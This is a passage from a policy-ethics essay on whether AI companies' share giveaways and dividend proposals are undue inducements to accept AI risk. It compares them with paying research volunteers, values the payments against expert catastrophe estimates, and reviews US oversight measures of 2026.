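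David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, thinks AI companies brought the demand for redistribution on themselves. In *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* (Nusca, 2026), he blames their chief executives for dwelling on AI's dangers, including massive job losses, without explaining its benefits. By the time they began to back away from those claims, he wrote, they had damaged public trust. He opposes the Sanders proposal, but says he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". His account helps explain why a public stake appeals even to conservatives, but it doesn't explain why a company would offer one voluntarily.

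Other observers infer the motive from the timing. Rao (2026) notes in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child* that the pledge came as technology firms were trying to win over an increasingly skeptical public. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a publicity stunt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control". The newsletter Popular Information headlined its story on Musk's pledge *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts* (Crosby, 2026).

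The evidence on timing is mixed. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* relays a report that Altman first pitched government stakes to Trump in early 2025, well before this year's polls. Gifts to children's accounts also have a history outside AI. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife gave $6.25 billion, or $250 each for up to 25 million children. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted an "incredible outpouring" of similar gifts, including from billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). An opinion piece in the Miami Herald suggests that the rich are giving because they have reason to worry in a time of profound technological change. That motive is also defensive, but it responds to resentment of wealth more than to fear of AI.

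Some of the offers may also be aimed more at officials than at the public. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5 percent proposal was a "political move" to gain favor with the administration.

It seems likely that some donors hope to improve AI's reputation. But drug companies also pay volunteers to get them to say yes, and few ethicists think this alone makes the payment wrong. It matters more whether the offers will work, which nobody has tested. The Swiss waste survey suggests they might not.

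### Gifts, stakes and reasons

A company can give people a reason to think AI is safer by publishing test results, letting outsiders examine its models or delaying a release until it has fixed a fault. Giving people shares in the company provides no such reason, so if a family lowers its estimate of the danger after receiving stock, it is responding to something other than evidence.

A gift may create goodwill, which then requires nothing further from the giver, while a stake gives the holder a continuing interest in the company's success. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical blog post, calls the 5 percent plan transparently a way to align everyone with the profits of AI vendors. It adds that a wealth fund would advertise AI as a world-changing technology that everybody must support. If so, the offers may make people expect larger benefits from AI, even if they don't change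 how dangerous it seems.

An exception to the claim that the offers give no reason for confidence is the public commission in the Sanders bill. If it used its votes to block dangerous decisions, the risk would fall, and people would have a good reason to accept AI on those grounds.

The other exception is the risk of losing a job. Money makes unemployment less harmful, whereas it can't make a biological weapon less deadly, so a large enough dividend would be a sound reason to worry less about losing a job. The current sums are too small to justify that. Sanders's dividend of a little over $1,000 a year is less than a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker.

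### Grant and Sugarman's conditions

Grant and Sugarman's five conditions are a way to judge whether the AI offers go beyond ordinary persuasion.

The public's closest equivalent to a student's dependence on her professor is reliance on free AI services. A woman who uses a free assistant every day for work can oppose the company without losing access. A pause on new models would leave her the assistant she already has, and only a shutdown of existing systems would take it away. Most daily users told Just Capital that they supported pausing or slowing development, so reliance does not seem to have stopped them from objecting.

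Scientists with free access to Claude are in a slightly weaker position. A group that has rebuilt its work around that access has something to lose when the offer ends, so a member might hesitate to criticize Anthropic in public. But the group can pay for a subscription or switch to a rival, options a student doesn't have with a professor.

The dependence would be much more serious for people who had lost their wages to AI and were living on its dividends, though no current offer is large enough for that. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects to such dependence because these people's welfare would rise and fall with the companies that had put them out of work.

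**High risk.** This condition holds if expert estimates of catastrophic risk are even roughly right.

Grant and Sugarman were thinking of research that degrades the volunteer. The AI offers require nothing of the recipient, so they involve no degrading task. Some people still find the gift itself insulting. A reader who commented on Crosby's story compared Musk to the emperor Caligula, who supposedly threw coins to a crowd and laughed as people trampled one another. This is an objection to how the rich treat everyone else, and it would apply equally if SpaceX did not develop AI.

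**An aversion that only a large incentive can overcome.** A research team learns how averse people are to a study when too few volunteer and it has to raise the fee. AI companies have never had to do this, because they build their systems without asking the public to enroll. The size of a SpaceX share or a dividend is therefore no evidence of how strongly people object. A town that accepted a data center only after the developer had raised its offer several times would be a better example of this kind of aversion.

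Some people think nobody should build very powerful AI, whatever the benefits. If one of them dropped her opposition because her daughter had received shares, the gift would have overcome an objection of principle. But she doesn't have to drop her opposition to keep the shares, and she could not refuse them.

High risk is therefore the only condition that plausibly applies to everyone, while a minority has a principled aversion. By this test, the offers are less troubling than a large fee for a dangerous and repugnant experiment. They could become more troubling if people came to depend on the benefits.

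### Whether refusing the risk is reasonable

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed practical safety measures.

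Saeri and colleagues counted several kinds of outcome as catastrophic, including more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than 2 percent of the stock that Sanders's fund would hold. The experts may therefore have pictured different disasters when they gave these estimates. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon made with AI could belong to more than one, so the percentages can't be added together. A panel of people who work on AI risk may also take it more seriously than other experts would.

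Estimates of the chance of human extinction are lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which subject experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4 percent. Both groups made their forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that people should not accept risks of this kind on a developer's word. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and his family. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström concedes that AI may bring far greater benefits, but points out that far more people could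 die and nobody knows the odds.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would accept more risk than Häggström's passenger. He coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would tolerate in exchange for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström thinks the actual risk is well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each product separately. If every new model had a separate 2 percent chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, since the chance of survival would be 0.98^35, or about 49 percent.

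Aaronson accepts a risk for reasons unrelated to a dividend, and paying a dividend to someone who shares those reasons does not wrong them. The premise requires only that refusing is also reasonable, and it is hard to call refusal foolish at a 3 percent risk of extinction, or even at 0.4 percent. The premise would be much weaker if the risk were a large financial loss and a few years of disruption.

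### One person's consent and a public's acceptance

A volunteer can avoid a study's risks by not taking part, but a citizen who turns down a dividend still faces the risk from AI. Häggström concludes that informed consent could not work for a whole population. If everyone had a veto, one objector could stop any project that affected many people, and technological progress would halt. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

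That weakens the companies' position, because even a population happy with its dividends would not have consented the way a volunteer does. If 60 percent of Americans were content and 40 percent were not, paying the 40 percent would at best compensate them for a risk that others had accepted on their behalf.

Häggström thinks collective consent could be a partial substitute. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He saw nothing like that when he wrote in August 2025.

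A dividend need not spoil such an election. People often vote for parties that promise them pensions or tax cuts, and we don't usually call this an undue inducement. Vote buying is illegal partly because the buyer pays only those who vote as he wishes. Sanders's dividend would go to supporters and opponents alike, under a law that voters could repeal. A company's gift is further from normal politics. Cellini objects that Trump Accounts let the donor choose the asset, the timing and how long recipients must wait to sell, which makes the contribution a private gift delivered by the government. He would prefer public institutions to pay any AI dividend under rules set by law.

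Even when a law establishes it, an AI dividend differs from a tax cut. Voters who regret a tax cut can reverse it at the next election, just as a volunteer who regrets joining a trial can leave. If voters accept a risk from AI and the worst happens, they may have no chance to change their minds. Acceptance that people can't withdraw needs a stronger justification than acceptance they can, and a lack of protest is a weak one.

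The critics are therefore right about acquiescence in the strict sense. If people stop objecting because they feel grateful, or because they have come to think of AI as partly theirs, their silence does not show that the risk is justified. But the criticism does not apply to a public that debated the danger and the money together and chose both.

### Paying some people for risks to others

The diver risks her own life, but most of the people whom AI puts at risk would get nothing from the American offers. Sanders's dividend would go to about 340 million people, roughly 4 percent of the world's population, while an AI-assisted pandemic would spread beyond the United States. Within the United States, an adult without children would receive nothing from SpaceX.

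If American voters supported faster AI development because it paid them, they would be accepting money for a danger that falls mostly on foreigners. That would be closer to bribery than to undue inducement, though it would be unusual bribery because each voter has little influence and may never think of the money as a bribe.

Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but developers, governments and regulators to be the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, which arises when those who can prevent a harm do not suffer it.

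### The government as shareholder and regulator

People who cannot individually refuse a risk rely on the government to refuse it for them. Several of the proposals would give the government a financial interest in accepting the risk, making it both shareholder and referee, as The Next Web puts it.

Ethan Zuckerman, who writes on technology and the public sphere, suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that such a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Oligarch Watch's *An AI Trojan Horse* argues that if Americans' wealth depended on a few companies, the government would have grounds to treat them as too big to fail. The public might then both bear the risk and pay for a bailout. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a possible government "backstop" for the company's financing. After criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither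 had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

Sacks, who wants less regulation than most of these critics, also warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could produce a central government AI with power over information and behavior.

The strength of the conflict would depend on the size of the stake. If delaying a model cut 10 percent from the value of the companies involved, a government holding 5 percent of OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, less than a tenth of 1 percent of its annual revenue. The fund in Sanders's bill would lose $700 billion, and each person's dividend would fall by about $100. His bill therefore creates the larger conflict of interest, though it also gives the public the votes to act against that conflict.

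Governments have often regulated industries that pay them. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* notes that governments tax cigarettes but strictly control them, and that the United Kingdom promoted electric cars while collecting revenue from fossil fuels. The US government already takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits, so it had a financial interest in AI's success before anyone proposed giving it a stake. But a company that loses money pays little income tax. OpenAI burned $8 billion last year, according to Oligarch Watch, so shares would give the government a much more immediate interest in its value than taxes do.

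The federal government's stake in Intel is the nearest American precedent. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* notes that the administration reversed its position and supported the company after taking shares in it, and Axios reports that the share price had risen nearly 400 percent by July. One case cannot show that the stake changed policy. The comparison with AI companies is also limited, because Intel makes chips and the government was not deciding at the same time whether Intel's next product was too dangerous to sell.

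### How much risk the money would offset

All of this assumes that the sums are large enough to affect people. One way to check is to calculate how much risk each sum would compensate for at the rate the US government uses.

Federal agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. The Department of Transportation put it at $13.7 million for 2024. The figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what any one person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Dividing a payment by $13.7 million therefore gives the risk of death that it would offset.

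| Offer | Amount per person | Risk of death it would offset |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's dividend | About $1,030 a year | 1 in 13,300 each year |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, shared among all Americans | $125 once | 1 in 109,000 once |
| 5 percent of all the companies in Sanders's bill | About $2,060 once | 1 in 6,700 once |
| Two SpaceX shares at October's price | $292 once, for children only | 1 in 47,000 once |

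For comparison, about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1 in 8,700 people. Sanders's dividend, the largest of the regular payments, would not quite compensate a person for a year's risk of dying on the roads.

Whether the dividend would cover the risk from AI depends on the forecast. A 3 percent chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over about 75 years, is a risk of 1 in 2,500 a year, which would take about $5,500 per person each year to offset. The dividend would pay less than a fifth of that, and OpenAI's one-off $125 would cover about eight days. With the superforecasters' 0.4 percent, the amount needed falls to about $700 a year, which the dividend would more than cover, while OpenAI's $125 would cover about nine weeks.

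Smaller catastrophes add little to the shortfall. If every catastrophe in the 21.5 percent estimate for dangerous capabilities killed exactly one million people, spread evenly across the world, each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 37,000 over five years, a risk valued at about $74 a year. Almost all of the shortfall therefore comes from the possibility that AI kills everyone, or at least a large share of humanity. Over five years, the dividend falls short once the chance of that exceeds about 0.04 percent.

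The calculation makes the offers look better by understating the loss from extinction. Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, but someone facing extinction would also lose her children and everyone else she cares about. But the calculation also leaves out other benefits AI might bring her, such as better medicine, which could be worth more than any of these payments.

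These sums seem too small to overwhelm anyone's judgment, which weakens the comparison with a large research fee. They could still have some influence, since a family may feel grateful for $292 without considering what the payer gets in return. Grant and Sugarman did not think the amount alone made an offer undue.

If the higher forecasts are right, the more obvious fault of the offers is that they exploit people by underpaying them. This is worse than underpaying a neighbor to shovel snow, because the neighbor can refuse. A closer comparison is a government taking someone's land for a road, which the owner cannot refuse. But the US Constitution entitles her to just compensation, and a court can decide the amount. In the AI offers, except Sanders's, the company or its owner decides the amount.

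Raising the payments to match the experts' forecast would bring back the original worry. At about $5,500 a person, a family of four would receive about $22,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the median American household income. A family that had come to rely on the money would have a strong reason not to look closely at the danger it was meant to compensate them for.

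## The argument that generous benefits wrong no one

Defenders of generous payment would argue that if that family has to live with the danger anyway, it is better off with the $22,000. Many bioethicists now reason this way about paying research participants. In 2025, 64 people and organizations signed an open letter by Abadie and colleagues urging ethics committees to ask whether a payment is enough instead of whether it is too much.

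Three of the four main arguments on this side come from research ethics. The fourth is that AI companies owe the public a share of the gains, and a dividend pays what they owe.

### Reasonable and unreasonable risks

Emanuel's argument is a dilemma. If a study's risks are reasonable for an unpaid volunteer, money only adds a benefit, so the choice to take part is still reasonable. If the risks are not reasonable, researchers should not run the study whatever it pays, and the fault lies in the study. He made this case in "Undue Inducement: Nonsense on Stilts?" (2005), published in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. The title borrows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's insult for natural rights.

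*Resuscitating undue inducement* (Global Bioethics, 2008) illustrates the argument with a researcher who offers a poor farmer in Zimbabwe a Mercedes. Offering the car for joining a highly risky drug trial would be manipulative, but offering it for answering a household survey would just be stupid and wouldn't wrong the farmer.

Much of the argument depends on what makes a risk reasonable. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to Emanuel in the same issue with *Undue Inducements and Reasonable Risks*, whose subtitle is about whether economics, "the dismal science", will lead to dismal research ethics. An economist might call a risk reasonable when a well-informed person accepts it for the pay offered. The dilemma then fails, because the pay helps to make the risk reasonable. A commercial diver would not repair pipelines for nothing, yet few people conclude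 that her job is wrong at any wage. Emanuel needs a sense of "reasonable" that excludes payment. American ethics committees have one, since they leave out the fee when they weigh a study's risks.

A committee that accepts the dilemma still has to decide how much risk is too much, and experts disagree. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) reviews the literature on trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and reports interviews with 45 scientists and ethicists. Some writers propose no upper limit on risk for healthy volunteers. Others would allow as much risk as firefighters or kidney donors take. Most agreed only that infection trials with very high risks would be wrong.

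Committees do seem to prevent most dangerous infection trials. In *Payment in challenge studies*, Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020) report only four serious adverse events among volunteers in modern infection trials. The record may be incomplete, though. One researcher told Jamrozik and Selgelid about an unpublished case in which a volunteer apparently developed arthritis after an infection trial.

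Another objection would hold even if committees never misjudged a risk. A surgeon can recommend an operation that any sensible patient would accept and still wrong the patient by operating without valid consent. Al and colleagues think payment can similarly spoil consent, as when a woman distrusts the researchers but cannot resist the fee. Their objection is about whether the choice to join is really hers, whereas Emanuel's dilemma is about whether joining is a good choice for her.

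Abadie and colleagues answer that a committee with doubts about consent should improve the consent process, not lower the payment. That helps a volunteer who misunderstands the study, but Al's volunteer fully understands it. A better answer for her case is that people usually can refuse, as more than half of the patients offered $500 in Halpern's smoking trial did. Nobody has shown the same for sums that would change a person's life. The dilemma therefore gives good reason to think that a large fee cannot turn a good bargain into a bad one, but it leaves open whether someone who accepts such a fee has consented freely.

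### The comparison with paying less

Suppose two volunteers spend the same week in the same trial, and one receives £500 and the other £3,000. They run the same risk, but the second is £2,500 better off. If a committee cuts her fee to £500 to protect her, she loses that £2,500 and still runs the same risk.

The liveliest debate about this argument concerns deliberate infection trials. These trials can test a vaccine on fewer than 100 people, while an ordinary field trial may need thousands, but they make healthy people ill for the benefit of others. Jonathan Anomaly and Julian Savulescu argue in *Compensation for cures* that if you may do something for free, you may do it for any amount of money. They conclude that researchers should be free to pay these volunteers any amount, if the volunteers understand the risks and the study is valuable enough to justify them.

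Anomaly and Savulescu imagine a trial of an antibiotic that could save many lives but carries a 10 percent chance of death. Very few people volunteer for $10,000. They ask how experts would know whether another $5,000 would make someone less able to think it through. Experts probably wouldn't know. But at the rate US agencies use to value the risk of death, a 10 percent chance is worth about $1.37 million, and people generally want more than the standard rate for a risk that large. A volunteer who accepted $15,000 would receive about 1 percent of the $1.37 million. Anomaly and Savulescu hold that people are exploited when they receive too little for risky work, so by their own standard exploitation is a much worse problem in this trial than undue inducement.

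Grimwade and colleagues asked 264 members of the British public and 36 experts what volunteers in infection trials should earn. On average, the public wanted about three times the minimum wage, then around £8 an hour, and the experts wanted more than twice the minimum wage. In the 25 real trials that the experts described, average pay was £10.51 an hour. Of two trials of the same pathogen, both in poorer countries, one paid £15.36 a day and the other £38.50. No expert thought the pay in their own trial was too high, and four thought it was too low.

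The two groups disagreed more sharply about paying for risk. Ninety-two percent of the public thought payment should take risk into account and volunteers should also be compensated if harmed, compared with 28 percent of the experts. Yet 72 percent of the public agreed that large payments could impair volunteers' judgment. Many people evidently worry about undue inducement but still want volunteers to earn more for taking risks.

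Grimwade and colleagues propose paying an unskilled worker's wage plus an amount for risk, which is the opposite of what CIOMS recommends. Researchers could base the extra amount on the value of a statistical life, or on the premiums workers earn in dangerous jobs. At the American value of a statistical life, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would add $1,370 to the fee, and a 1 in 1,000 chance would add $13,700.

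The comparison with paying less is unfair to the people whom a cap would keep out. Suppose 100 people would join a trial for £500 and 160 would join for £3,000. A cap at £500 costs the first 100 people £2,500 each and gives them nothing in return. The other 60 would not join under the cap, so they would get neither the money nor the infection. If most of them would have regretted joining, the cap protects them. Ambuehl's gambling experiment suggests that this group is also likely to include a larger share of people who find the study hard to understand.

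Whether the cap does more good than harm depends on how many of the 60 would be making a mistake. Ambuehl looked for cases where higher pay did more harm than good and found none. A committee could also protect the 60 without taking anything from the 100, by testing whether volunteers understand what they are agreeing to.

Al and colleagues worry that higher pay may attract more poor people before it interests anyone else, since people who volunteer repeatedly for trials are mostly poor. Abadie and colleagues fear instead that low pay leaves the risks to people desperate enough to take them for very little. Chi and colleagues describe the same problem between countries as "ethics dumping", in which sponsors keep payments low by running studies where people have few other sources of cash.

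There is not enough evidence to say who is right. In the five trials that offered patients £100, the money had the most effect on people with middle incomes. But both sides worry mainly about healthy volunteers.

Al and colleagues also argue that a cap on incentives deprives no one of anything, since nobody has a claim to an incentive. But people can lose out without having a claim. A legal ceiling on nurses' pay would hurt nurses, even though no nurse has a right to a particular salary.

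### Pay for dangerous work

Coal miners, soldiers and construction workers on tall buildings accept danger for money, and few people think the state should lower their wages to protect their judgment. Critics of payment caps think ethics committees are paternalistic toward research volunteers, restricting their choices for their own good. Largent and Fernandez Lynch found no good reason to treat research as an exception. Largent and colleagues add that an approved study is less risky than mining or military service, which people also take up to escape poverty.

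Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Roth (2020) point out in *Payment in challenge studies from an economics perspective* that labor law protects workers by setting minimum wages, not maximum ones. They add that capping volunteers' pay raises concerns about illegal price-fixing.

Committees can be excessively cautious. Global Bioethics describes members seriously debating whether $5 would overwhelm someone in a poor country and whether $2 would be better. Some investigators in central Africa suspected that the ethical concern was just a way to save research money.

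Al and colleagues reply that a cap can also protect other people. If reluctant volunteers enrolled for the money, the public might lose trust in medical research, and patients who need new treatments would suffer. A cap meant to prevent that would not be paternalistic, because its purpose would not be to protect volunteers from themselves. Jamrozik and Selgelid raise a similar concern about risk. If a volunteer were severely harmed, the public reaction could lead to a moratorium on all infection trials, including the safe ones.

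These are better reasons to limit the danger than to limit the fee. A death in a trial would damage trust whether the volunteer had received $200 or $20,000, though newspapers might make more of the larger sum. Safety rules for dangerous jobs likewise apply at any wage. A mine owner may pay as much as he likes for work underground, but he cannot pay miners extra to go without ventilation. The comparison with jobs therefore supports unlimited pay only where someone other than the worker has already limited the risk.

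Infection trials also show that a volunteer's freedom to take money for becoming ill does not extend to making others ill. Volunteers can pass the infection on, so Anomaly and Savulescu mostly accept that committees should require measures to protect people outside the study.

### Whether the public is owed a share

In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps and kept them secret for about a century to protect their business, although the forceps could have saved mothers and babies elsewhere. In 1959 Volvo let its competitors use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, start from these two cases and argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They accept that inventors may deserve more than other people,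 and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so his conclusion applies to his own employer.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments:

- **Human rights.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. People who lack food, health care or schooling have a claim to technology that is the best feasible way to provide them. If governments fail to meet that claim, the duty can pass to whoever controls the technology.
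- **Beneficence.** Anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it. Building AI is expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the cost should be judged against the possible gains.
- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a rich country. This is unfair, and technology is a powerful way to reduce the unfairness.
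- **Shared knowledge.** AI companies draw on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and the work of miners, teachers and taxpayers. People who contribute to a joint effort should get something back.
- **The world economy.** Countries and companies trade under rules that many people cannot escape and that leave many of them poor. Those who profit from these rules, or have the power to make up for their effects, have a duty to help.

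The human rights argument supports benefits only until a person's basic needs are met, so it would justify giving a great deal to a hungry family in a poor country and very little to a comfortable one in Ohio. The other four arguments have no such cutoff.

The argument from shared knowledge comes closest to describing an ordinary debt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh test it against the view of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that people owe anything for benefits they merely receive. In his best-known example, neighbors set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. A man who has enjoyed listening does not owe them a day of entertainment in return.

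Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers differ from this listener because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale, train their systems on it and sell the results. They accept that the companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but doubt that everyone who contributed has been fairly paid. The answer is most convincing for people whose writing the companies used for training, and weaker for those who contributed indirectly, such as a farmer whose taxes helped pay for a university.

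A company could not cite these arguments to justify a particular dividend. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not favor any one method of sharing, and think that free or affordable products may sometimes be enough. They also think everyone in the world is owed a share, so a company that paid only Americans would pay a small fraction of the people it owed.

None of the five arguments depends on exposure to risk, so all of them would apply to a harmless technology. Risk appears only in the paper's final section, in a list of further arguments that the authors do not develop. One is that advanced technology often exposes people to widely dispersed risk, "with compensation or payment potentially owed to those affected".

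A developed version might run as follows. A company that exposes people to a danger they did not agree to owes them compensation, and owes more if the danger is greater. Unlike the five arguments, this one includes a rough figure, the $700 to $5,500 per person each year that would offset the forecast risk of extinction. The company would have to pay in advance, because nobody would be alive to receive the money after an extinction.

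Such a payment would not make it right to impose the danger. A driver who hits a parked car has to pay for the damage, but paying does not give her the right to hit it again. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from a technology, the claim to a say in how it is governed, and the need to control its risks. They think the last two are probably valid too, so a company that paid its dividend in full could still owe the public a vote and safety measures.

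### Debts and inducements

In *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants*, Różyńska (2022) sorts payments by their effect on the volunteer. Recompense only makes up for a loss, while remuneration leaves her with a gain. Remuneration can be a reward, which should match the value of her contribution, including the risk she took, or a price, which is whatever the market requires.

A debt resembles recompense or a reward, because the amount depends on what the recipient has lost or contributed, whereas an inducement resembles a price, because the payer needs to offer only enough to get agreement. A company that only wants support has no reason to keep paying people who will always oppose it. If it owes them the money, they don't have to be grateful for it, and the company has to pay them even though they oppose it.

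Różyńska objects to treating incentives as a separate kind of payment because "incentive" describes the payer's intention, while the other labels describe the effect on the recipient. The same payment can therefore be both owed to someone and meant to persuade them.

Suppose an AI company owes every household $1,000, and the public is about to vote on a law that would halt the company's next model. The company pays everyone a week before the vote and runs advertisements about its generosity. The households have received only what they were owed, and they should keep it. A critic who wanted the company to wait until after the vote would be asking it to delay paying a debt.

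The company was nevertheless wrong to choose the payment date to suit itself, since a debtor should pay as soon as the money is due. It was also wrong to present a debt as a gift so that people would feel grateful for something they were entitled to. The payment is not an undue inducement on most definitions, but the company used the campaign around it to seek political support without giving people more than it owed them.

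American labor law restricts well-timed benefits even when they come without conditions. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled against Exchange Parts, a Texas company that had improved its overtime and vacation terms shortly before its employees voted on joining a union. The improvements were permanent, and employees could vote as they liked. But the court thought they would see that a company able to grant benefits could also stop, and it described the danger as "a fist inside the velvet glove". A family that hopes for a SpaceX share every year could draw the same conclusion, since the gifts continue only if Musk is willing. Alaskans have less reason to, because state law provides their dividend every year.

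### When people bear the risk either way

Emanuel's dilemma works in research because a committee judges the risk without considering the fee, and the study does not go ahead if the risk is unreasonable. With AI, the companies are already building the systems, and the voters who might judge the risk unreasonable are among those who would receive the money. It is reasonable for any parent to accept a share, since doing so adds nothing to the family's danger, but the money may still affect the public's judgment of AI. Largent and colleagues concede that if nobody can rely on the oversight of research, it would be wrong to invite people to take part at all, and payment would be moot. Emanuel is still right that people who think the risk is unreasonable should oppose the risk itself, because canceling the dividend would not reduce it.

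The charge of paternalism mostly doesn't apply here. It rests on a person's right to risk her own life for money, but a voter who accepts faster AI development for $1,000 a year is also accepting the danger for her neighbors. The charge does apply to critics who would deny people a dividend only because it might sway them, since adults can take a check and still vote against the company that sent it.

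The comparison with paying less is stronger for AI than for trials. Nobody is exposed to AI because of a dividend, so there is no equivalent of the 60 people who join a trial only when the fee goes up. If the danger is the same with or without a dividend, everyone who receives one is better off.

The comparison fails if the payment itself increases the danger, for example by persuading voters to accept faster development, and a small increase would be enough. At the US government's rate, Sanders's dividend would compensate for only about half a percentage point of extra risk of death over 75 years. Its recipients would be worse off if the dividend raised the risk of extinction this century from the subject experts' estimate of 3 percent to more than about 3.6 percent. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 percent, the threshold would be nearly 1 percent.

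OpenAI's one-off $125 would stop being worthwhile if it raised the risk from 3 percent to about 3.001 percent. Nobody could measure a change that small. A gift of $125 probably changes few minds, but it would not have to change many to leave its recipients worse off.

The claim that the public is owed a share is the least affected, because it doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. The version based on bearing risk applies even more clearly to the public than to volunteers, because volunteers have agreed to a risk and a fee, while people exposed to AI have agreed to neither.

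Anomaly and Savulescu would let researchers pay volunteers any amount, but they make an exception for exchanges that begin unfairly. Their example is a company that dumps pollution in your backyard and then asks how much you would pay it to stop. An AI company that sends out dividends behaves better, since it pays people instead of charging them. It is more like a polluter that mails the homeowner a check every year. She may cash the checks and still demand that the company stop dumping.

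## Safeguards for research volunteers and their counterparts for AI offers

Regulators of medical research limit the study itself, so that a volunteer who is swayed by a large fee comes to little harm. Similarly, a homeowner can accept a polluter's money without much worry if a court or an environmental agency can still order the company to stop dumping. Most of the safeguards for research volunteers have some counterpart in AI policy in late 2026, but the counterparts are often voluntary or secret.

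### Who judges the risk

An American researcher who wants to pay volunteers must first send a review board the study plan, the consent form, the advertisements, and the proposed payments and their timing. The board decides before recruitment starts, and university officials cannot approve a study it has rejected. The board can also stop a study if volunteers suffer unexpected serious harm. A company testing a new drug in people for the first time must also send its data to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold.

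AI developers also have a 30-day review, but it is optional. In a June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. He specified that nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concludes that this ended talk of an "FDA for AI", but that the government benchmark Trump ordered at the same time could support a mandatory system later.

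The benchmark covers only models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are powerful enough for the framework. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity. Trump did not ask the agencies to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or put people out of work. An ethics committee that reviewed a drug trial this way would check one narrow risk and leave the risks of the drug itself to the sponsor.

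In practice the government has gone further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access altogether. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress objects that Congress never explicitly gave the president this power.

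Someone outside the companies can block a model in the United States, but the public doesn't know what standard applies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the pattern of company-by-company interventions a "shadow AI policy". Research ethics committees also usually meet in private, but the criteria they apply are public.

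The legal basis is also weak. The law journal Just Security argued that the administration could not impose licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. Because OpenAI's delay was formally voluntary, a court would have little to strike down. A company that refused such a request might win in court. Export controls are an awkward substitute for a safety law because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to protect Americans from it.

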